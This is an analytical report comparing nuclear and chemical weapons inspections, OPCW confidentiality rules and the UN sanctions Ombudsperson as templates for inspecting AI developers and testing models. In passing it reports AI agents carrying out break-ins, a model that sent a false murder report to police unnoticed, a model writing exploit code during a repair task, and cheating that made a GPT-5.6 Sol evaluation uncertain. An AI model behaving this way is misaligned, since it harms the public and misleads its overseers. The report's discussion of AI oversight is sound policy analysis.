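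Enforcement is the strongest reason to doubt the IAEA as a model for AI. The agency cannot punish anyone, so it depends on the Security Council and the major powers. Iran accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions under the nuclear deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, which badly weakened the agreement. Wasil also points out that governments founded the IAEA after seeing what atomic bombs do, while experts still disagree about when and how AI might cause a catastrophe.

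A further difficulty is that the treaty's inspection duty applies only to states without nuclear weapons, which exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China. Most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries, so an AI treaty with the same exemption would miss nearly everything it was meant to inspect. Without the exemption, both governments would have to accept foreign inspectors in their most valuable companies. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called for "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, but Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* called the appeal unlikely to achieve much, largely because the US government opposed such agreements.

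Wasil replies that an agreement does not have to last forever, because even a decade of imperfect compliance could give researchers time to make advanced AI safer. This reasonably answers the fear that a major power will eventually leave, but it helps less if the power never joins or if inspectors work too slowly. The agency referred North Korea 51 days after its formal request, which was quick by diplomatic standards, but METR has often completed its entire test of a new model in less than half that time.

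### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for something more limited. Their open letter followed the summer's break-ins by AI agents and concerned models that can carry out cyberattacks. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) lists its three demands:

- developers should contain such models securely, which for now is safest if the models have no connection to the internet at all;
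- governments, with AI and security experts, should set up an international body to write standards for running connected models safely;
- developers should report failures of containment to that body and, in time, to the public.

The signatories considered voluntary commitments inadequate. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not show that AI threatens human existence.

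The letter partly supports his view. As quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, it calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". This does little to weaken the proposal, because containment standards and incident reports are good at preventing engineering failures. Airlines report their mistakes for the same reason, and they can do so without agreement on whether aircraft threaten humanity.

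The proposed registry would also depend on what developers declare, a weakness the IAEA discovered in Iraq. A developer might hide an incident or fail to notice it. Tamindir mentions a test in which one of Anthropic's models sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police, and the company took two months to find out. The letter asks for independent oversight of the most capable models, but the press accounts do not mention any power for the new body to enter a company and check its records. Governments could probably agree on standards and a registry much sooner than on inspectors. If reports later turned out to be incomplete, governments would have a reason to add inspections, just as Iraq's secret programme gave them a reason to adopt the Additional Protocol.

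## Chemical weapons inspections and the protection of industrial secrets

Nuclear inspectors deal mainly with governments and a small, closely regulated industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also inspects ordinary private companies, which worry, much as AI developers do, that a visitor will learn how their products are made. The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, in force since 1997, that bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* explains that the treaty reaches far into industry because many toxic chemicals and their ingredients also have peaceful uses. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make some plastics.

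### Declarations and routine visits

The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. A company declares what it makes to its government, which passes the declaration to the OPCW.

OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets stricter inspection rules for more dangerous chemicals. A country must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and inspectors can visit if the plant makes more than 200 tonnes. They give five days' notice and normally stay for no more than a day. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the thresholds are lower, the notice can be as short as two days, and the visit can last four. Officials from the host country escort the inspectors.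 In its guidance, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and clear up any doubts that arise during the visit.

### What inspectors must keep secret

The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits inspectors to the information they need. They cannot record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to chemical weapons. Sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked at the plant between visits. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a state gets 30 days' notice before OPCW clears an employee to see confidential information about it.

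Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's director-general thinks a leak could do damage. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) forbids states to use their right to classify information to hide a breach of the treaty.

If a state alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate. Those directly involved receive a full report, and other member states can ask for a version without the secrets. A state that is still dissatisfied can go to the Confidentiality Commission. Governments nominate the commission's 20 members, but they serve in a personal capacity, and the OPCW describes them as independent experts. The commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can give a binding ruling only if the dispute is between two states and both agree to accept one.

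The commission's dispute procedure helps companies less than their governments, because only states can use it and the treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. According to the OPCW (2016), nobody had brought the commission a dispute by 2016, when its members spent part of their eighteenth meeting rehearsing for one. The lack of cases may mean that the secrecy rules work, or only that companies seldom discover leaks.

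### A challenge inspection, step by step

Routine inspections cover only declared plants. The treaty also lets any member state request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, including undeclared sites. The OPCW's staff cannot start one. The director-general reminded governments in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that only they can act on an allegation.

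The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* reproduces the procedure. The accusing state must send its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the director-general and the Executive Council, a group of 41 governments that supervises the OPCW. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31 votes) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. An inspection therefore goes ahead unless a large majority objects, whereas the IAEA needs the state's consent for a special inspection.

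Inspectors in a challenge inspection cannot be nationals of the requesting state or the inspected state. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lists their deadlines.

| Time from the team's arrival in the country | What the inspected state must have done by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | Nothing yet; it learns the location of the site |
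| 12 hours after | Begun recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after | Accepted the boundary the accuser asked for, or proposed a wider one |
| 36 hours after | Taken the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours after | Let the team inside |

A guilty state could therefore have five days to clean up. Meanwhile the inspectors can take air, soil and waste-water samples at the boundary and check lorries as they leave, but they cannot search people or private cars. These rules make it hard to remove tonnes of chemicals unnoticed, but they would not stop an employee from carrying a model's weights out on a drive or sending them over a network.

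Inside, the team has 84 hours unless the state allows more. It works under managed access, an arrangement that lets inspectors answer their question while unrelated secrets stay covered. The state can:

- remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present;
- have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them;
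- in exceptional cases, admit only some of the inspectors to part of the site.

In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the accusation. Suppose a pesticide company has a secret reactor design. It could cover the reactor and let inspectors swab the outlet pipe, using an instrument that reports only listed chemicals. The inspectors would learn whether the reactor had been making a nerve agent, but not how the reactor works.

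The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days. It can point out secrets that should not leave the OPCW and propose other changes, but the OPCW decides whether to adopt them. The final report, due ten days later, must describe how much access the team received, so every other member will find out if a state refuses access.

The inspectors report facts, which governments then interpret. The Council considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, it may have to pay some of the costs. Both states can take part in the review. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, observes that the treaty is rather vague about who has the final say on whether a state broke it, though its voting rules imply that the Council can decide.

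### Why no state has requested one

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty came into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW still trains for them, and 13 inspectors practised with real chemical agents in Slovakia in May 2025.

The United States once considered requesting inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. John Bolton, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, explained its hesitation partly by calling the OPCW "a very troubled organization", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*. The rules also discourage requests. An accuser has to reveal evidence, which may expose an intelligence source. If the accused state uses its five days to hide evidence, the inspectors may find nothing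 and appear to clear it. The accused could then demand an inspection of the accuser. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* adds that states tend not to use such procedures against a country with a powerful protector.

Syria, which Russia protected, is the obvious example. On 14 April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites in response to a chemical attack in Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions whether one of the targets was justified. An inspection would at least have tested the American suspicions about that site, and a Syrian refusal would also have been informative.

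States have mostly preferred less confrontational methods. The OPCW has sent improvised missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. A state can also ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another state, which must answer within ten days. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain made such a request about Russia on 5 March 2026, and Russia replied on 13 March. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, 60 days after the request. At that point, a state with unresolved doubts can ask for a special session of all the members.

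### Split samples and the Salisbury poisoning

When inspectors send a sample away for analysis, the treaty requires at least two laboratories to test it. The inspected state can keep a portion of the sample or take a duplicate. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), the OPCW chooses from a list of designated laboratories, which must keep passing proficiency tests to stay on it.

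When inspectors split a sample between two laboratories and the inspected state, the state must explain, to dispute a result, why both laboratories made the same mistake and why its own portion gave a different result. Splitting a sample does not help if someone contaminated it beforehand, so inspectors also have to document who held it at every stage.

Britain relied on this system in March 2018, after someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury. Britain identified the poison itself and asked the OPCW to check. The OPCW's team collected its own blood and environmental samples and sent them to designated laboratories. In April it published a short summary that confirmed Britain's identification and described the poison as very pure, but did not name it. The name and chemical structure were in a confidential full report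 available to every member state, including Russia, so governments with their own chemists did not have to trust the summary as the public did.

The OPCW did not say who was responsible, because Britain had asked only about the chemical. The British government blames Russia. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office repeated the accusation in October 2026 in its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

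Two days after the summary appeared, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that an ingredient of BZ had been in a control sample it had prepared to check the laboratory's work. The control was a sign of careful testing, but the public summary had not mentioned it, so Lavrov could present the result as a suppressed finding.

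### Syria and the dispute over blame

At first the OPCW's investigators in Syria could establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons. A separate panel, run jointly with the UN, assigned blame. In 2016 the panel concluded that government forces had carried out at least three chlorine attacks, a finding President Assad's government called "absolutely false", according to The Century Foundation. In June 2018 a special session of the treaty's members gave the OPCW itself the power to identify those responsible, as CBW Events recounts. The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team issued its first report in April 2020. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) explains that in it the team blamed Syria for two sarin attacks on Ltamenah in 2017, three years after the country's declared stockpile was destroyed.

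Syria rejected the finding, and Russia has attacked the team's authority and methods. In 2021, Russia led an attempt to delete references to the team from the OPCW's annual report, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. TASS's *Russia calls for ending activities of OPCW Investigation and Identification Team* reports that in March 2026 Russia's envoy objected that assigning blame was outside the OPCW's mandate and that the team had not visited the site of a 2016 attack in Kafr Zita.

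The OPCW cites the 2018 vote to defend its authority to assign blame. This is a good defence because the treaty makes the conference of all its members responsible for reviewing compliance, though the text does not mention assigning blame. On methods, the team explained in its 2020 report that Syria had not let it in, so it had relied on interviews, samples, munition fragments and images. It claimed only "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria was responsible, and pointed out that it was not a court. Syria was poorly placed to object to the lack of a site visit, since it had refused entry, but the objection has some force because investigators who cannot visit a site depend on other people to collect and keep the samples.

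In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, they would restore those rights only if Syria took steps that included submitting a complete declaration of its chemical weapons programme. After Assad fell, the new government let inspectors in. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria had declared 26 sites and that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of undeclared munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria amended its declaration in June. At the end of that month 19 of the OPCW's 26 questions were still open, but Syria had regained its voting rights by October.

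These discoveries confirm the OPCW's old suspicion that Assad's declaration was incomplete. They also refute one defence argument, that Syria had no chemical weapons left to use, but they do not prove who attacked Ltamenah.

### How often treaties let the accused answer

A team at a 2026 AI safety hackathon tried to measure how well arms-control treaties balance inspection with the right to contest it. The team took 128 agreements from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden and scored each on access (the authority to inspect), recourse (the ability to challenge a finding) and burden (the weight of reporting and compliance). Access and burden rose almost together, but recourse did not keep up with either. Agreements between two states tended to have more inspection and heavier duties. Those with many members offered more consultation but weaker powers to inspect.

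A serious limit of this quick study is that its coding records whether an agreement contains a mechanism, but not whom the mechanism affects or whether anyone uses it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly mild on this measure, though it puts the burden of inspection on states without nuclear weapons. Similarly, a coder would presumably credit the chemical treaty with strong access because it allows an inspection that no state has requested. The pattern also does not show that stronger inspection causes weaker recourse. The EU's AI Act, for instance, gives the Commission access to a model's weights and lets developers appeal to a court.

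### An inspectorate with automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors used the same database to propose an inspectorate for a future AI treaty. Their article, which the Alva Myrdal Centre published after a research event in April 2026, examined 99 inspection mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

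The proposed body would therefore monitor continuously and remotely, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. It would inspect the largest facilities routinely, and others when a state asked or the data looked unusual. A large enough anomaly in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

Automatic triggers would remove the main political obstacle to challenge inspections but would also produce false alarms. If the inspection body checked 1,000 data centres every week and each check had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it would have to investigate about 52 innocent sites a year. A state could still refuse to admit the inspectors.

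The monitoring data could also expose secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that even summary records of chip use could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. A state that feared this would share less, so others would have more doubts and demand more access. Daley suggests letting the inspected party check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed.

Staffing would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for some senior engineers at AI companies. The OPCW normally makes inspectors leave after seven years. The loss of experience became such a problem that in 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors.

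### What model testers could borrow

Managed access would be the easiest to adopt, because developers already restrict what evaluators see. It would usefully add a duty to answer an evaluator's question some other way when access is refused. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or commercial reasons. Under a managed-access rule, if OpenAI withheld its training code, it might have to run Apollo's checking program on the code and hand over only the result. This works for narrow questions, such as whether training penalised a model for writing down deceptive reasoning. It works less well for an open search for dangers, because AI testers have no list of what to look for comparable to the treaty's schedules.

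Random selection would also help evaluators who cannot see everything. Suppose a developer has 100 sets of monitoring records, and five contain evidence of misbehaviour. An evaluator who picks 20 at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. If only one set contains such evidence, the chance falls to 20%. The developer would have to prove that the list of records was complete, because otherwise it could leave out those with evidence of misbehaviour.

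A developer could split a sample by giving two testing organisations the same version of a model, with a code calculated from the weights to prove that the copies match. The testers would need to agree beforehand on how to score the results, including how to count cheating, the issue that made METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol so uncertain. They would also need proficiency tests. An organiser could train a hidden ability into a small model and see which testers found it. Both organisations should probably work on the developer's servers to limit the risk of theft.

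The Salisbury reports suggest a way to handle redactions. METR could give its full findings on a developer to a few government bodies able to check them, such as AISI and the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary. The developer would have to consent or a law would have to require it, and the recipients would need secrecy rules at least as strict as the OPCW's. A commission could hear disputes, but it would need more power than the OPCW's commission, which deals with leaks and usually cannot make binding decisions. To settle the dispute over METR's November report, it would have to read the redacted passages and be able to order Anthropic to release those that did not need protection.

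A challenge inspection of a developer would require legislation. The EU could, for example, let its scientific panel start a test of a model unless three-quarters of the member states' representatives on the AI Board objected within a day. The treaty's five-day delay would be too long, because a developer can delete a model or alter its records in minutes. The law would have to require the developer to preserve both from the moment it received notice, and the inspectors would need an independent copy of the records to check that it had complied.

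## How people on a UN sanctions list contest secret evidence

People and organisations under UN terrorism sanctions may never see the evidence against them, because their accusers keep it secret. Managed access, by contrast, protects the secrets of the party under inspection. An AI developer would be in a similar position to those sanctioned if a government restricted its model on classified grounds. The sanctions don't apply to technology, but courts and the UN have spent more than 20 years working out how someone can contest a decision based on secret intelligence.

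A committee of the UN Security Council's 15 member governments keeps a list of people and groups it associates with Al-Qaida or Islamic State (ISIL). Every country must freeze their assets, refuse them entry and stop arms from reaching them. The Council used to aim sanctions mainly at states. The scholarly article *The UN Security Council Ombudsperson* links serious doubts about due process to the shift towards sanctioning individuals.

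Even basic facts on the list can be wrong. In March 2026 the committee listed a Ugandan woman it accused of arranging finance for ISIL. In July it moved her listed date of birth back seven years, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry* (2026).

### The Kadi cases

The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on 17 October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets two days later. Neither gave him reasons or evidence. Kadi sued in the EU courts, but in 2005 a lower court held that it had almost no power to review a measure the Security Council required.

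The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that ruling on 3 September 2008. The court said it could not review the Security Council's decision, but it had to review the EU regulation that carried it out. It accepted that the EU could freeze assets without warning, since a warning would give the owner time to move the money. But the EU then had to give Kadi its reasons as soon as possible and hear his reply, and it had done neither. The court gave the EU three months to correct this.

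The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, read his comments and kept him on the EU's list. One allegation was that an attack on an American site in Saudi Arabia might have been planned at a Bosnian bank in which Kadi held shares. Kadi denied any link to terrorism and asked for the evidence, but the Commission had only the summary.

On 18 July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for Kadi again. It held that a summary can be adequate notice if it is specific enough to answer. Once the person disputes it, the authority must substantiate at least one reason that would justify the listing, and the person does not have to prove the allegations false. The court found one allegation, about unnamed firms in Albania, too vague. The others were specific enough, but nobody had produced evidence to support them. The court did not fault the Commission for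 failing to disclose a file that only the UN committee held, but without that file the listing had no factual basis.

The judgment also set out how EU judges should handle secret evidence:

1. The authority cannot refuse to show the evidence to the judges on grounds of secrecy.
2. The judges decide whether there are good security reasons to keep it from the person.
3. If there are not, and the authority still refuses to disclose it, the judges decide the case on the disclosed material alone.
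4. If there are, the judges consider alternatives such as a summary, and decide how far the person's inability to answer the evidence reduces its weight.

The committee had already removed Kadi from the UN's list in October 2012, 11 years after listing him, through a procedure created in the meantime.

### The Ombudsperson's procedure

The Security Council created the post of Ombudsperson in resolution 1904 in December 2009, partly because rulings like the one in 2008 had made the list harder for governments to enforce. Anyone on the list can petition the Ombudsperson without a government's support. Richard Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia, took up the post in 2022, as European Sanctions' *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed* (2022) reported.

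Resolution 2734, adopted in June 2024, contains the current rules. The Ombudsperson first spends four months, or up to six, asking governments for information and supporting documents. The Ombudsperson then spends two to four months in dialogue with the petitioner, which normally includes an interview in person. After that, the Ombudsperson sends the committee a report recommending that it keep or remove the name.

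The Ombudsperson considers whether there is a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing now. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) explains that this is not a review of the original decision. A petitioner can therefore come off the list if they never had anything to do with Al-Qaida, or if they once helped it but have convincingly broken with it. The Ombudsperson also does not have to accept a national court's findings and can examine the evidence behind them.

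A name normally stays on the list if the Ombudsperson recommends keeping it. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. If the members disagree, any one of them can have the question sent to the Security Council within those 60 days. The sanctions then continue until the Council decides, and a permanent member could veto the removal.

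This 2011 rule reverses the committee's usual practice, under which a single objection blocks a removal. A government that wants to keep someone listed against the Ombudsperson's advice must either persuade every other member or take the dispute to the Council. In the rule's first decade, no government did either.

The case of Yassine Chekkouri, whom the committee removed in 2024, shows how long the procedure takes.

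| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 June 2023 | The committee receives the petition and information-gathering begins |
| 23 December 2023 | Information-gathering ends and the dialogue begins |
| 23 April 2024 | The Ombudsperson submits the report |
| 21 June 2024 | The Ombudsperson presents it to the committee |
| 23 August 2024 | The committee removes the name |
| 6 September 2024 | Chekkouri receives formal notice and a redacted report |

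The final stage is shorter when the committee refuses a petition. In three other recent cases, it decided to keep the petitioner on the list the same day the Ombudsperson presented the report.

The UN Office of the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 petitions by 28 March 2025, according to its *Доклад Канцелярии Омбудсмена* (2025). The committee had decided 105 of them through the full procedure, granting 72 and refusing 33. It removed another name on 9 June 2025, according to a UN announcement reposted by Bahamas Customs, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*. The 69% success rate suggests that the procedure is effective, but it does not show that 69% of listings were mistakes, because some petitioners had changed since being listed and people with strong cases are probably more likely to apply.

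### When a government will not show its file

The Ombudsperson cannot order a government to hand over intelligence. The office has instead negotiated 22 agreements or arrangements for seeing classified or confidential material, and one government has shared material case by case. The office's public list includes the United States, Britain and France, but not Russia or China, the Security Council's other two permanent members. An agreement can settle in advance what the Ombudsperson may write about the material, so the two sides do not have to negotiate this during a case with strict deadlines.

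The petitioner still does not see the classified material, but the Ombudsperson, who is independent of the accusing government, does and can question the petitioner after reading it. For instance, if a secret report placed the petitioner in a certain city in a given year, the Ombudsperson could ask where the petitioner travelled that year without mentioning the report.

Some governments never answer requests from the Ombudsperson's office, and seven failed to do so in the two cases it completed between March and September 2024. The Ombudsperson must then rely on what other governments, public sources and the petitioner provide. Malanjum argued that once a petitioner has answered the published reasons, the governments behind the listing must add to those reasons or explain why they still hold. A government that withholds its file therefore risks losing the case. This helps the petitioner less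 if the file contains evidence in the petitioner's favour, because the Ombudsperson will never know about it.

### Special advocates and the gist of the case

National courts have tried giving the accused a lawyer who can read the secret file. Britain introduced these lawyers, called special advocates, in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Chahal v United Kingdom* that a man facing deportation on security grounds had no proper way to challenge his detention. A special advocate has a security clearance and argues for the person in closed hearings, but after reading the secret material cannot discuss the case with that person without permission.

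This restriction can make the advocate nearly useless, because the person may be the only one who knows the innocent explanation. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), which concerned foreigners whom Britain had detained as suspected terrorists, the European Court of Human Rights held that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. If the government alleges that someone attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, the person can offer an alibi even if the source stays secret. Two of the detainees had seen evidence that they raised or moved money, but the evidence linking the money to terrorism was secret, so the court found that they had not had a fair chance to reply.

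Four months later, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*, Britain's highest court applied the same rule to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. If the government will not disclose the minimum, which lawyers call the "gist" of the case, it cannot rely decisively on the secret evidence. The government later withdrew the orders on AF and another man rather than reveal more.

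The rule can also protect companies. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal held that Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from Britain's financial sector, was entitled to this kind of disclosure. But in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was not entitled to the gist of the secret evidence in his discrimination claim, where his liberty was not at stake.

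American law generally gives the accused less. Judges can read classified evidence without anyone present to argue the other side, as the law allowed in Anthropic's case before the D.C. Circuit. The US Treasury has made its sanctions decisions easier to contest. Mondaq's *A New Beginning* reports that since 29 June 2026, people on the Treasury's list can ask for a document identifying the unclassified evidence behind their listing. The document may reveal little if the decisive evidence is classified.

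The Ombudsperson can talk to the petitioner after reading the secret file but does not represent them. A special advocate is on the accused person's side but has to stop talking to them after reading it. Combining the two roles would protect the accused better than either does alone, although more people would then see the secret evidence.

### Criticisms of the Ombudsperson

The Ombudsperson's office covers only the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. People on the UN's other lists, such as those for particular countries, have to use a "focal point" in the UN Secretariat. In 2024 the Security Council let the focal point gather more information, but it still cannot recommend removal. United Nations (2024) statistics include at least four people whom committees removed at a government's request while the focal point was still handling their petitions. A government's support may therefore matter more than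 the petitioner's arguments. Governments that oppose extending the Ombudsperson's role argue that country sanctions are often part of peace negotiations. That is a reason for the Council to keep control of the timing, but it does not justify keeping sanctions on someone who was wrongly listed.

The Ombudsperson's independence is also incomplete. Malanjum worked under a consultant's contract that depended on the annual budget, and the UN Secretariat controls the office's administration. During a funding crisis in the winter of 2024–2025, he had to cancel an interview with a petitioner and obtain a two-month extension to hold it later. He resigned effective 1 October 2025. In response to such concerns, the Council has affirmed that the Ombudsperson must not take instructions from any government, and in 2024 it renewed the mandate for three years. Malanjum acknowledged that the Secretariat increasingly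 let him manage his own staff, but said the structural problem remained.

The committee can also slow the procedure, because the 60 days do not start until it has considered the report. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) found that divisions among Council members had left sanctions committees functioning only minimally that year.

The Ombudsperson's reports are not public, so outsiders cannot see how the Ombudsperson weighs evidence, and lawyers preparing petitions cannot study earlier cases. Petitioners used to receive only a summary, but since 2024 they have received the report with security-sensitive passages removed. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports on people the committee had removed from the list. He recognized the main objection, that governments might share less intelligence if they expected published reports to discuss it. Publishing only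 the general reasoning would avoid most of that risk.

### What a developer or tester would gain and lose

No government has used this procedure for an AI model, so its effects there can only be inferred. A developer would probably benefit most from receiving the gist of the secret evidence. In June 2026, one sentence explaining that Fable 5 had written exploit code when asked to repair software would have let Anthropic start its comparison tests at once. A reviewer with security clearance could then have read the government's file, questioned the company's engineers and recommended an outcome that would take effect unless several departments agreed to override it.

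Disclosing the gist of the evidence to a developer might also be safer than disclosing it to a terrorism suspect. The suspect may be able to identify an informer, whereas a developer that learns of a jailbreak can repair it. But sometimes even the gist would reveal the secret. If a model had found a software flaw that an intelligence agency was using for espionage, even a short description could lead the software's maker to fix the flaw. Under the British rule, the agency would have to reveal the flaw or stop relying on that evidence, which might allow a dangerous model to return to the market.

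Delay would harm the developer most. Chekkouri stayed under sanctions for the 14 months his petition took, and many AI models are obsolete within that time. A procedure for AI would need to finish in weeks and have a reviewer with technical staff. The Ombudsperson considers only whether a listing is justified now. Under the same rule, a developer that repaired its model might have the order against it lifted without ever learning whether the order was justified when it was made.

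An independent reviewer could confirm a classified finding by a government tester such as CAISI, which the public would otherwise have to take on trust. The tester would have to open its methods to criticism, and its finding could be set aside if another agency refused to release the underlying intelligence. A private tester such as METR would gain little unless the reviewer could also read evidence that developers redact. People who think a model is too dangerous would gain nothing, because the Ombudsperson hears only requests to lift a restriction.
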